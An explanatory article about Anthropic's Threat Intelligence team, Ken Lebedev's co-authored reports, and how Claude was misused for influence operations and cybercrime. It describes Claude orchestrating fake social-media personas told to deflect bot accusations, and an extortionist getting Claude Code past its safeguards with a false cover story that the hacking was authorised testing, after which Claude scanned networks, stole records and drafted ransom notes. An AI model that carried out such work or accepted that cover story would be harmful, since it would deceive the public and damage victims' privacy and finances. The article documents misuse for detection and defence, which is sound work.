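# Ken Lebedev and Anthropic's reports on malicious uses of Claude

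## Ken Lebedev and the Threat Intelligence team at Anthropic

Ken Lebedev is a member of the Threat Intelligence team at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. The team looks for people who use Claude to do harm, investigates what they did, bans their accounts and publishes some of the cases. Lebedev's name appears on two of its publications from 2025, a study of a business that used Claude to run fake social media accounts for political clients and a longer report on cybercrime and fraud.

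Security companies and governments have employed people to find, investigate and describe threat actors since long before chatbots existed. A threat actor is a person or group that tries to use a system to do harm. Conventional investigators mostly see what an attacker leaves behind on a victim's machine. Anthropic's investigators can, under access rules, read what the attacker typed to Claude while planning and carrying out the attack, but they see much less of what happened afterwards.

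### The publications that carry Lebedev's name

The influence study, *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms*, came out in April 2025. The Hacker News (2025), a cybersecurity news site, credited it to "researchers Ken Lebedev, Alex Moix, and Jacob Klein". The academic paper *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) cites it under the same names in the same order.

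The study accompanied Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), a web page that has "March 2025" in its full title but is dated 23 April. The page summarises the influence operation and adds three shorter cases: an attempt to get into security cameras with leaked passwords, a recruitment fraud, and a novice who built malware. Lebedev may have worked on those three cases, since he signed the companion study, but this is a fairly weak inference because the page names no authors and could draw on the work of anybody in the team.

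The second signed work is Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, whose last page lists Alex Moix, Ken Lebedev and Jacob Klein as authors, without their job titles or individual contributions. More is public about Moix and Klein than about Lebedev. Klein heads the team and previously built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to the speaker profile *Jacob Klein* on the RSA Conference's website. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), published in September, still described Klein as the team's head. Moix is an investigator and appeared with Klein in Anthropic's video about the August report. A transcript of the video is on Hugging Face.

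Lebedev is not credited on Anthropic's later reports. The company published its November 2025 account of an AI-run espionage campaign without authors' names. Kyla Guru, Moix and Klein signed a statistical study of banned accounts in June 2026, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, credits the Threat Intelligence team collectively. All of Lebedev's public work is joint, so readers cannot separate Lebedev's judgement from the team's or the company's.

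### How the team works

Threat Intelligence is a team within Safeguards, the part of Anthropic that tries to prevent misuse of its models. The team's web page, *Threat Intelligence*, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

Detection can start from Anthropic's automated tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners, or open sources such as news reports and hacking forums. An investigator then examines the activity to establish what the actor was doing and how. Anthropic attributes the activity to a particular actor only "where the evidence allows", and the evidence is often limited. In the influence case, Anthropic found the political narratives consistent with a state-affiliated campaign but did not name a state. It disrupts malicious activity by banning the accounts involved.

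The last two steps are meant to remain useful after a ban, because a banned user can open another account. After the largest extortion case in the August report, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of activity, added a second detection method to its routine enforcement, and shared technical indicators with partners. In the video on Hugging Face, Klein and Moix explain that these indicators are items such as IP and email addresses, which another company can search for among its own users.

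Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* gives a clearer idea of the week-to-week work. Applicants should be able to query databases and write Python, and should have experience of tracking threat actors on both the ordinary web and the dark web. The duties include designing "abuse signals", writing intelligence reports and maintaining relations with government. The team also looks for new ways to evade Anthropic's own safeguards, according to the RSA Conference profile.

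Anthropic internally assigns a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number to some actors it has observed abusing AI. In the August 2025 report, GTG-2002 is the extortionist and GTG-5004 is a seller of ransomware. Investigators and partners can use the number to refer to the same actor over time without knowing a name, so a number doesn't mean that Anthropic has identified the actor.

### Why classifiers need a safety net

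Claude's training to refuse harmful requests is the first barrier. The second is a set of classifiers that automatically check users' requests and Claude's answers, and flag or block what looks harmful. Klein and Moix describe further layers in the video: rules that are run afterwards on the text of prompts, checks for suspicious signs when someone opens an account, and sharing information with governments and other companies.

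Anthropic describes its intelligence programme as a "safety net", meant to find harms that the standard detection missed and to learn how bad actors use the models. The net is necessary because a typical classifier, which scores one exchange at a time, misses some harms. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, including Klein, describes two kinds. The first is harm that exists only in the aggregate. A request to click a button on a website may come from a developer testing a page or from a click farm defrauding advertisers, and the single request looks the same in both cases. The second is harm that nobody foresaw, because developers train a classifier on a list of harms drawn up beforehand.

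People can't read everything that the classifiers let through because there is too much of it. Doing so would close both gaps, but it would also be an enormous intrusion on ordinary users. Anthropic instead had Claude read the conversations and condense them in two different ways.

### Clio: patterns across many users

Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", analyzes usage across many users at once. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe its pipeline in *Clio*.

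1. For each conversation, the system extracts "facets", meaning attributes such as the language, the number of turns and the topic. It counts some of these directly and uses a model for the others. The topic facet, for instance, is a short description of what the user wanted.
2. It converts each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides these points into a chosen number of groups. It assigns every point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.
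3. A model looks at sample conversations from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and a summary for it.
4. The system sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad themes down to thousands of narrow ones, which an analyst can browse on a map.

Nobody has to specify in advance what to look for. Because the method groups conversations by meaning, rewording a prompt is not enough to evade it, though it might be enough to evade a search for particular strings of text. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at only $48.81.

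For research on everyday use, Clio has several privacy barriers. The models must leave out personal details when they summarise, and the system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. A final model audits what remains. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems of this kind, describes the audit as a grade from 1 (direct identifiers such as names) to 5 (only general details).

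The version of Clio used for safety work drops both the minimum cluster size and the final audit. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that a small number of staff can link its results back to individual accounts. That makes it useful to investigators, but it also means that "privacy-preserving", a phrase Anthropic also applies to Clio in the August report, describes the research version better than the safety version.

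Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that in late September 2024 the tool found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to ask Claude for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, so staff saw the abuse only when conversations from many accounts appeared in one cluster. They investigated the accounts and then removed the network. Anthropic does not ban anyone on Clio's output alone.

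Anthropic also uses Clio to check its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning conversations were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71). But the classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user had asked for a translation, and they raised false alarms over job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Because the comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, it could not reveal harms that both the model and the classifiers missed.

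It is harder to judge how far to trust the clusters themselves. On 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. But those conversations were generated from a neat scheme of topics, and none of the simulated users was trying to hide anything. According to the same paper, Clio cannot determine what a user intends or prove that some kind of abuse is absent. Safety runs also exclude some customers, including trusted organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from retaining their data.

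### Hierarchical summarization: one user in depth

Hierarchical summarization typically starts with a single user's exchanges. A model first condenses each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), into a summary of a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the language. These summaries are short enough for the model to read hundreds at once and write a second summary of the user's overall activity. In it, the model sorts the possible harms into tiers of severity and cites the exchanges that support its assessment.

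A human reviewer reads this last document first. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of the others, in case the summary has picked out only the incriminating parts. Sumers and colleagues had staff compare summaries of single exchanges with the originals, and found that 96% of the summaries were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough. The instructions also require the model to flag plainly harmful behaviour that is not on its list, and it flagged users' attempts to buy precursors for explosives.

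These figures come from monitoring one feature, Claude's ability to operate a computer. The worst abuse found there, outside deliberate tests, was some advertising spam on online marketplaces. Two months later, Anthropic listed the method, along with Clio and the classifiers, among the tools it had used to detect and investigate the influence operation and the three shorter cases. It did not specify which tool had found which case.

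### How two cases came to light

The August 2025 report gives more detail about where its leads came from. Investigators found the extortionist by ad hoc threat hunting, which means searching activity on a hunch or hypothesis without waiting for an alarm. Press reports and private exchanges with other companies led them to North Koreans who held remote jobs under false identities. In another North Korean case, automated checks banned two of four new accounts before anyone typed a prompt, and the actor abandoned the other two.

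Anthropic used Clio to find a Russian-speaking developer who was using Claude to write malware and disguise it as programs such as Zoom. The developer kept refining the code with Claude's help, through the website, the programming interface and the coding agent Claude Code. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio picks up only what recurs across many conversations and is of no use for a single instance of extreme misuse. But with the minimum cluster size switched off, one persistent user could plausibly produce a visible cluster. This is a guess, because Anthropic does not describe the search. Investigators also had evidence from outside their own logs, since samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, within two hours of Claude generating the code.

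Anthropic learned of the romance-scam bot through a lead from an independent researcher. The bot ran on the messaging service Telegram and had more than 10,000 users a month. It offered them several companies' AI models for writing to the people they meant to defraud, and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model". The conversations alone would have given an investigator little evidence of fraud, because people commonly ask chatbots for a warm reply to a message or a compliment on a photograph. The evidence was in how the operator marketed the service on Telegram, outside the conversations that Clio and the classifiers analyse.

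## The influence operation that let Claude direct fake accounts

The influence operation in Lebedev's first signed study also relied on requests that look harmless individually, such as asking whether a particular account should like a particular post. An influence operation is a covert effort to shift public or political opinion, often through fake accounts. This one's operator sold the work to clients in several countries, a business Anthropic calls influence-as-a-service. Such clients don't need their own propagandists and can more easily deny involvement.

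Propagandists already used language models to write posts, while a person or a simple script decided which account would publish them and where. In this operation, Claude also made such decisions. Using a model to direct other accounts or tools, rather than only to write text for them, is called orchestration, and Anthropic singled it out as especially novel. The operation was only partly automatic. The operator built the system around Claude, its political objectives followed the clients' interests, and Anthropic describes such use as "semi-autonomous".

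### Clients and messages

The operator managed more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, which engaged with tens of thousands of real people's accounts. No post went viral. The same software served at least four separate campaigns, according to The Hacker News, and the messages varied with the client. Some promoted the United Arab Emirates as a better place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others addressed European audiences about energy security, or Iranian audiences about cultural identity. The accounts also supported Albanian figures, attacked opposition politicians in a European country that the investigators did not name, and promoted development projects and certain politicians in Kenya. They mostly expressed moderate views, and the operator wanted them to last.

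Anthropic seems right not to have named a state, even though the operation resembled state-affiliated campaigns. A government might pay for praise of the Emirates' business climate, but so might a property developer or a trade association, and readers can't tell from the text of a post which of them did.

### From a persona record to an action

Each account had a persona, an invented identity with its own politics, language and history. The operator stored the personas in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that software can read and update.

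As an invented example, a persona's record might describe a retired engineer in Hamburg who writes in German, leans to the centre-right and worries about heating costs. The record also includes the client's theme, the security of Europe's energy supply, and a log of the account's recent activity. Claude is given the record and a stranger's post, and picks one of four options.

- The stranger complains about a gas bill. Claude chooses to comment and writes two mild sentences in the engineer's voice.
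- The stranger posts a photograph of a new grandchild. The engineer likes it, which has nothing to do with energy but keeps up the acquaintance.
- The stranger links to an article about gas storage that suits the client. The engineer shares it.
- The stranger is arguing about football. The engineer ignores it.

With a different record, say that of a young climate campaigner, the same gas bill might call for a different comment or none.

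The records kept the accounts consistent. A language model does not by itself remember what it wrote for an account last week, so without a record the engineer's age, opinions or home town might differ between X and Facebook. Lebedev, Moix and Klein wrote that operators could also use the records to track and update persona attributes, engagement history and narrative themes "across multiple accounts simultaneously". Claude also wrote prompts for two image-generation tools and evaluated the resulting images.

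The accounts had instructions to respond with humour and sarcasm when other users accused them of being bots. This was probably because a flat denial invites a demand for proof, which a fake person can't supply, whereas many real people would answer with a joke. Staying out of arguments may also have helped the operator, who was selling moderate views, keep the accounts from becoming extreme. In tests on small language models, Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, found that personas held to their ideology more strongly and produced more extreme content when they had to counter someone's arguments.

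Olejnik also found that persona design explained the models' behaviour better than the choice of model did. If that holds for larger systems, an operator banned by Anthropic could move the same records to another company's model, or to one running on the operator's own computer, with little loss. But defenders can look for the same consistency, because real people behave less regularly.

### An old tactic with less labour

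Fake accounts were used to build relationships with real users long before language models could help. *Engaging with others*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, analysed the English-language Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran from 2015 to 2017. New accounts first replied to prominent people in the communities the agency wanted to enter. They then built followings with a roughly equal mix of their own posts and retweets. Around the 2016 US election, the political accounts switched almost entirely to retweeting users outside the agency. They amplified more than 100,000 accounts, mostly small ones that shared the persona's politics.

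Anthropic's case was new in that Claude chose how the fake accounts responded to posts. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *IO Factory* that human operators could write plausible replies but were expensive, slow and hard to scale. Older bots were cheap but poor at conversation. A model that reads each post and picks a response removes much of that trade-off.

A test by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga shows more clearly how cheap the automation has become. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the centre bought fake engagement for 126 of its own non-political posts between September and November 2025. It paid €252 for about 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views across seven platforms, and counted some 30,000 fake accounts behind them. Four weeks later, 43% of the fake engagement on X and 79% of that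 on Facebook was still up. The operator in Anthropic's report had used the same two platforms.

The centre also tested what it calls AI-enabled orchestration. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the posts for an invented character, an image service drew the same character each time, and other software made videos, published everything and logged the results. After the initial set-up nobody had to intervene, and the system published on every platform in the experiment. Ten euros would pay for hundreds of videos or thousands of images. But the system did not read strangers' posts and choose among responses, so the test shows that automated publishing is cheap but does not show how well Claude's part in the 2025 operation works.

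A comparison by the company Cyabra, in the same publication, comes closer. It found that newer fake accounts interacted less with each other and more with real users than fake accounts from 2018–2023 did, often by commenting under posts by journalists and influencers. Cyabra classed as fake 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025. Those labels depend on its own detection system, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues call the Polish case only indicative of a pattern. Still, Cyabra, which examined published social media comments, and Anthropic, which examined the instructions behind such comments, both describe accounts that insert themselves into other people's conversations.

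### Rating an operation by how far it spreads

Investigators commonly rate influence operations on a scale that Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the network-analysis company Graphika, proposed in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out six categories:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads either in one community across several platforms or in several communities on one platform.
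3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Researchers who expose an operation seldom know its goal and can't easily question the people it reached. Nimmo therefore based the scale only on evidence that others can see and verify as soon as a post appears. Analysts can apply the scale without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour, which Brookings presents as an advantage.

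Based on the published facts, the 2025 operation would probably fall in Category Two or Three of Nimmo's scale, since it used two platforms and addressed audiences in several countries. A hundred crude bots pasting slogans in the same places could get the same rating. Lebedev, Moix and Klein objected to this limitation. The operator wanted lasting relationships with real users, so the lack of a viral post did not mean that the operation had failed. They asked for frameworks "centered around relationship building and community integration" to be used alongside Nimmo's scale.

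Research gives some support to the idea that acquaintance matters. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, drawing on earlier persuasion research, list trust in the source, repetition and familiarity among the things that affect how people interpret a message. A persona that has chatted with someone for months has had time to become familiar, earn trust and repeat its messages.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, quotes the three investigators' request and tries to meet it. It accepts Nimmo's scale for operations that need to go viral and proposes a wider framework for those that don't. The framework adds one-to-one interactions between people and AI, integration into communities, and "information inherent to models", which presumably refers to slanted material that a model has absorbed and repeats to its users.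 The paper applies the framework to case studies and concludes that the framework measures their impact accurately where Nimmo's scale falls short. That conclusion is hard to verify, because checking a rating requires independent knowledge of how the operation affected its audience, which investigators usually lack.

The same gap is the main objection to the claim that the 2025 operation mattered. "Engaged with tens of thousands of accounts" describes what the fake accounts did. If the engineer from Hamburg likes a stranger's photograph, that counts as engagement even if the stranger never notices. Anthropic gives no figure in its summary for how many people answered or followed the accounts, or how many changed their minds. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) distinguishes "potential impact", which analysts infer from traces such as reach and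 engagement, from "effective impact", meaning changed attitudes or actions offline. Establishing effective impact often takes research with human subjects. EU DisinfoLab compared six frameworks, including Nimmo's, and found some speculation about cause and effect in all of them.

*IO Factory* suggests what records a proper answer would need. Its simulation of up to 100,000 artificial users tracks whether a post became visible to a user, whether the user encountered it and whether the encounter changed the number representing the user's belief. The researchers then run the simulation with the same population but without the propagandists, and subtract the change in belief in that run from the change in the first. The result describes simulated people, and Olejnik, Dong and colleagues do not offer it as an estimate of real persuasion. For the 2025 operation, Anthropic could see the instructions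 at the start of this chain of events and some of the contacts, but it had no comparison group.

I would therefore count the case as good evidence of a new method and as almost no evidence of an effect on opinion.

OpenAI has reasoned similarly. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) calls a Chinese-origin campaign against American data centres significant because the operators were testing messages against AI infrastructure, even though it found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own accounts. OpenAI was itself a target of the campaign, which is a reason to treat its view of the campaign's importance with some care.

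### The influence cases of September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to use Nimmo's scale despite the call for a new measure. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that OpenAI placed a Russian campaign it exposed in August 2026 at the low end of level three. Anthropic used the scale for eight of the nine influence cases in its September 2026 report. The table gives Anthropic's own attributions and ratings.

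| Who ran the operation | Main use of Claude | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking actor in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff management for a pro-Russian radio station | Four |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | A platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia | Two |
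| Four users supplying Russian state media | Translation, editing and broadcast copy | None given |
| Actors tied to three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals and personas | Three |
| One actor in Bangladesh | Batches of invented news supporting the Awami League party | Three |
| People linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK | Impersonation, profiling and propaganda | Two |
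| One actor in Kenya | Batches of 50 pro-government tweets | One |
| An actor linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, testimony and target lists | Three |

The French and Turkish companies, like the 2025 operator, sold influence as a service. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Few real readers responded. The Istanbul company's platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and used voter records to target all 222 Malaysian constituencies. Its dashboards showed engagement in the millions for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures, and the company had a reason to show clients large numbers.

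Most of the content in the nine cases drew little or no authentic engagement, partly because Anthropic sees operations while their operators are still preparing them and stopped several before they reached an audience. The content that reached the most people did so through state media, which already had listeners and viewers. The Central African operation was rated Category Four because a radio station broadcast its material every day. Scripts written by a person would have reached the same listeners.

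The ratings are rather loose. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, yet it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. It put LKM's sites in Category Two, although they addressed readers on six continents.

The MEK case is the best support for the argument the investigators made in 2025. The actors had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, some of them inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The network also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people, and it sorted targets by city, occupation, political alignment and arrest history.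 Category Two reflects only how far the group's propaganda spread. What someone in Iran with an arrest record told the impostor could endanger them, whether or not anyone's opinion changed.

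## How much Claude helped criminals

The effects of crime are easier to measure than those of persuasion, since a stolen database leaves clearer traces than a changed opinion. It is still hard to tell how much of the damage is due to AI, because the criminal might have managed without it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines "uplift" as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

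In August 2025, Anthropic made a strong claim of this kind, that AI "lowers the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime". For that to be true of a particular case, four things have to hold:

- The actor lacked a skill that the crime required.
- Claude supplied it.
- The actor could not easily have got it elsewhere, for instance from another model, a ready-made tool or a hired helper.
- Harm followed.

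A skilled criminal who works faster with Claude also gains something, but no barrier has fallen.

Researchers can directly measure how much an AI helps people if they control who gets it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five laboratory tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group that had the internet or a group that had models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Criminal cases have no control group, so investigators must guess what an extortionist would have done without Claude.

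### Three kinds of help in March 2025

The three shorter cases that Anthropic published alongside the influence study involve quite different kinds of help.

The actor who wanted to break into security cameras was already a capable developer. They had access to commercial databases of breached passwords and to private groups that trade stealer logs, which are files of passwords and other data taken from infected computers. Claude reorganised the actor's existing software to make it easier to maintain, wrote scripts to collect the addresses of possible targets, and improved the search features. A competent programmer could have done all of this alone, so Claude mostly saved the actor time.

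In the recruitment fraud, the operators posed as hiring managers at real companies and approached job seekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. They pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to rewrite it as a native speaker would. In this case Claude supplied, within seconds, a skill the operators lacked, but another chatbot or a friend with good English could have polished the text just as well.

The novice who built malware is the only one of the three who may have gained a new technical ability. This actor started with a basic toolkit, probably obtained ready-made, and used Claude to add facial recognition and dark web searches. A simple script for generating malware grew into a program with a graphical interface. Anthropic concluded that AI could "flatten the learning curve" for such people. That seems plausible, although the added features do not prove that the malware worked.

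Anthropic did not confirm any successful real-world use in the three cases. They are evidence of what people tried to do with Claude, and the novice's case is also evidence of fast learning, but none of them is evidence of harm.

### From advising to acting

In those cases, Claude produced text or code that a person then had to use. The extortionist GTG-2002, however, used the coding agent Claude Code to carry out much of the attack.

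An intruder using an ordinary chatbot asks what to try, types the command, copies the result back and asks again. A coding agent can run the command, read the result and choose the next step, so the intruder can set a goal and check in occasionally. The August report calls this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), an academic study of underground forums, calls the term misleading because the models mostly do fairly basic programming.

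GTG-2002 gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, including a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped the actor move through the networks behind them, and collected passwords. It copied and sorted medical, financial and personal records. It then studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The actor threatened to publish the stolen records instead of locking the victims' files, as ransomware does.

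It is unclear how many organisations the actor broke into. The full report describes the operation as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services, while Anthropic's shorter announcement says the actor "targeted" at least 17. Neither description means that the actor broke into all of them. The actor certainly broke into some, because Claude extracted data from a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers. But a simulated working summary in the report also includes an entry for abandoned targets.

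The ransom figures are also inconsistent. Anthropic gives the demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in one passage and as "occasionally exceeding $500,000" in another. It reports no payments. Demands are a poor guide to losses, since 69% of ransomware victims in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches did not pay, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) by the security blogger jcmunera.

It is fairly clear that Claude did much of the work and that harm followed. The evidence that the extortionist lacked skill is weaker. The instruction file set out the extortionist's own preferred methods, which suggests some experience. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* also says that the intrusions began from already compromised remote-access connections, with people "very much in the loop". The case is better evidence that one person can now do the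 work of a team than that a beginner can become an extortionist.

### People who seemed unable to work without Claude

The August report makes its case about beginners mainly with two other examples.

Before language models were available, North Korea was already placing IT workers in foreign companies under false names to earn money in defiance of sanctions. The regime used to train these workers for years at places such as Kim Il Sung University, and could send abroad only as many as it could train. Anthropic concluded that Claude and other models had removed this limit. It found that 61% of the workers' use of Claude was for building the parts of websites and apps that users see, 26% was for general programming, 10% was for job interview preparation and 3% was for work on servers and databases. About 80% of the use appeared to come from people who already had jobs.

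These percentages show what the workers used Claude for, and many competent web developers would have a similar breakdown. Some of the workers' questions were elementary, which is better evidence that they depended on Claude. Anthropic's simulated examples include asking how to use Outlook and what a message about a picnic meant. But Anthropic does not say how many workers asked such questions, and someone who asks for help with everything may still be able to do some of it alone.

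The harm was real. Public reporting placed such workers at Fortune 500 companies, and the FBI estimates that the schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* describes a North Korean campaign that used around 15,000 stolen identities. Neither number measures how much AI added to what the schemes already earned.

GTG-5004, a seller based in the United Kingdom, offered ransomware on criminal forums from at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a full kit with a control panel for managing victims cost $800, and a separate tool for hiding programs from security software cost $1,200. According to Anthropic, the seller could not write or repair the encryption and other core parts without Claude. Its investigators analysed the product and considered it capable, so this is the clearest case in the August report of Claude supplying a missing technical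 skill.

But Anthropic names no victim of this ransomware and does not report how many times it was sold. Criminals could already buy ransomware from other sellers, so Claude may have helped the seller more than the buyers. The case would matter much more if the new ransomware was cheaper or better than competing products, but Anthropic did not publish that comparison.

Most of the other actors in the report needed Claude less. A Chinese actor used it for nine months against Vietnamese targets and appears to have compromised major telecommunications companies. A member of a Russian-language forum used it to build profiles of victims from stealer logs. A Spanish-speaking dealer in stolen payment cards used it to improve a service that checked whether the cards still worked. Another actor used it to build a shop for synthetic identities. Anthropic describes the first three as technically skilled.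 Only a minority of the cases therefore support the claim that AI lets unskilled people commit sophisticated crimes.

### A year of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a broader sample than a few striking cases. They summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do at each stage of an intrusion. This produced 13,873 observations.

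Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% worked on malware, and 64.7% tried to disguise files or information. Only 6.5% used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. GTG-2002 was therefore unusual in having Claude work inside its victims' systems, even though 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, which can run commands.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

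The score also doesn't measure uplift. Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add their components instead, because they want to notice dangerous work before anyone gets hurt. That is sensible for an early-warning system, but it means an account can score highly even if there is no victim. The score also doesn't subtract what the actor could have done with other tools.

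Verizon's breach study used eleven months of the same data, covering 793 actors. jcmunera reports that less than 1% of these actors were in the high or critical categories. The rise in risk was thus almost entirely a move from low to medium. Verizon also found that the median requested technique already had 55 known examples of malware that could perform it, and that fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one or none.

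This is the best evidence in the data on whether criminals could have got the same help elsewhere, and it mostly suggests that they could. It isn't conclusive, because a beginner may be unable to find, adapt or operate an existing program, while Claude can write a custom one and explain the error messages.

Guru and colleagues also found that an actor's skill was only weakly related to risk. When they removed technical sophistication from the risk score, its correlation with the remaining parts was 0.28, so it accounts for only about 8% of the variation. This fits the idea that AI lets weaker actors do more dangerous things, but the choice of accounts could produce a similar result, because unskilled users who ask for nothing dangerous are unlikely to be banned and skilled users who hide well may never be caught. Andrew Reddie notes in Berkeley Risk and Security Lab's *Key Takeaways from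 Anthropic's Year-long Cyber Threat Map* (2026) that the sample contains only actors who chose to use AI, and that they may already have been more sophisticated than the average cybercriminal. Anthropic also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the percentages do not describe all the accounts it banned, let alone all cybercriminals.

### Sophistication as a clue to the attacker

Investigators used to treat a large set of custom tools and many simultaneous victims as signs of a well-funded team, and often of a state. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation".

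One of its examples is a lone French-speaking hacker who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks for political ends. Anthropic tracked 42 organisations as targets, and the hacker got inside at least 14 of them. The August 2025 figures did not separate organisations that were targeted from those that were breached. The hacker also built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement and filled it with tens of millions of rows of stolen and leaked data. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters collected login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers of a software provider in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group worked in a similar way, and Anthropic linked it to the Russian state based on its targets, its language and public reporting.

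These cases are stronger evidence of harm than those of 2025, and they show large gains in speed and scale. But the methods were mostly familiar, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. The hacktivist did exploit a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates found several unknown vulnerabilities in a security product. Anthropic still concluded that no operation depended on an entirely new kind of technique.

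People also kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including whom to attack and how to make money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so how much Claude did on its own is a poor measure of the damage.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The security team at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, found a similar attacker but had no access to the attacker's chats. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group that got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker had left plans, victims' details and source code on a publicly accessible server. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, but the investigators worked from the attacker's own files and found that the attacker had used AI models from at least two companies.

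AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. AI made up for some of this lack of skill by writing the tools and the step-by-step plans, and the attacker stole complete password databases from several organisations. The firewalls had weak passwords and no second login check, and the attacker exploited no flaw in the firewalls themselves. AI gave the attacker far more reach, but not an expert's ability to solve problems. When a plan failed because a system was patched or a connection closed, the attacker usually could not adapt it and moved on to an easier victim.

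Hughes and colleagues found that AI helped beginners even less. They collected 97,895 AI-related threads from underground forums, from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. People who could already program used chatbots much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets. Beginners got little from chatbots and did better with ready-made scripts. One forum user explained that someone who doesn't understand code can't tell which part is broken or properly ask the model to fix it. AI made more of a difference in work that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots, filling websites with text to attract search traffic, and some romance scams.

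The researchers then added data up to July 2026. By then, many forum members were using Claude to code, mostly for ordinary software tasks, and newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results without expertise.

The forums also offer some evidence that Claude's help was not easy to replace. Although ready-made malware may be easy to find, members apparently had trouble finding an unrestricted assistant as good as the leading models. They complained that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, often stopped working within days or a week. Models they could run on their own computers were slower and worse.

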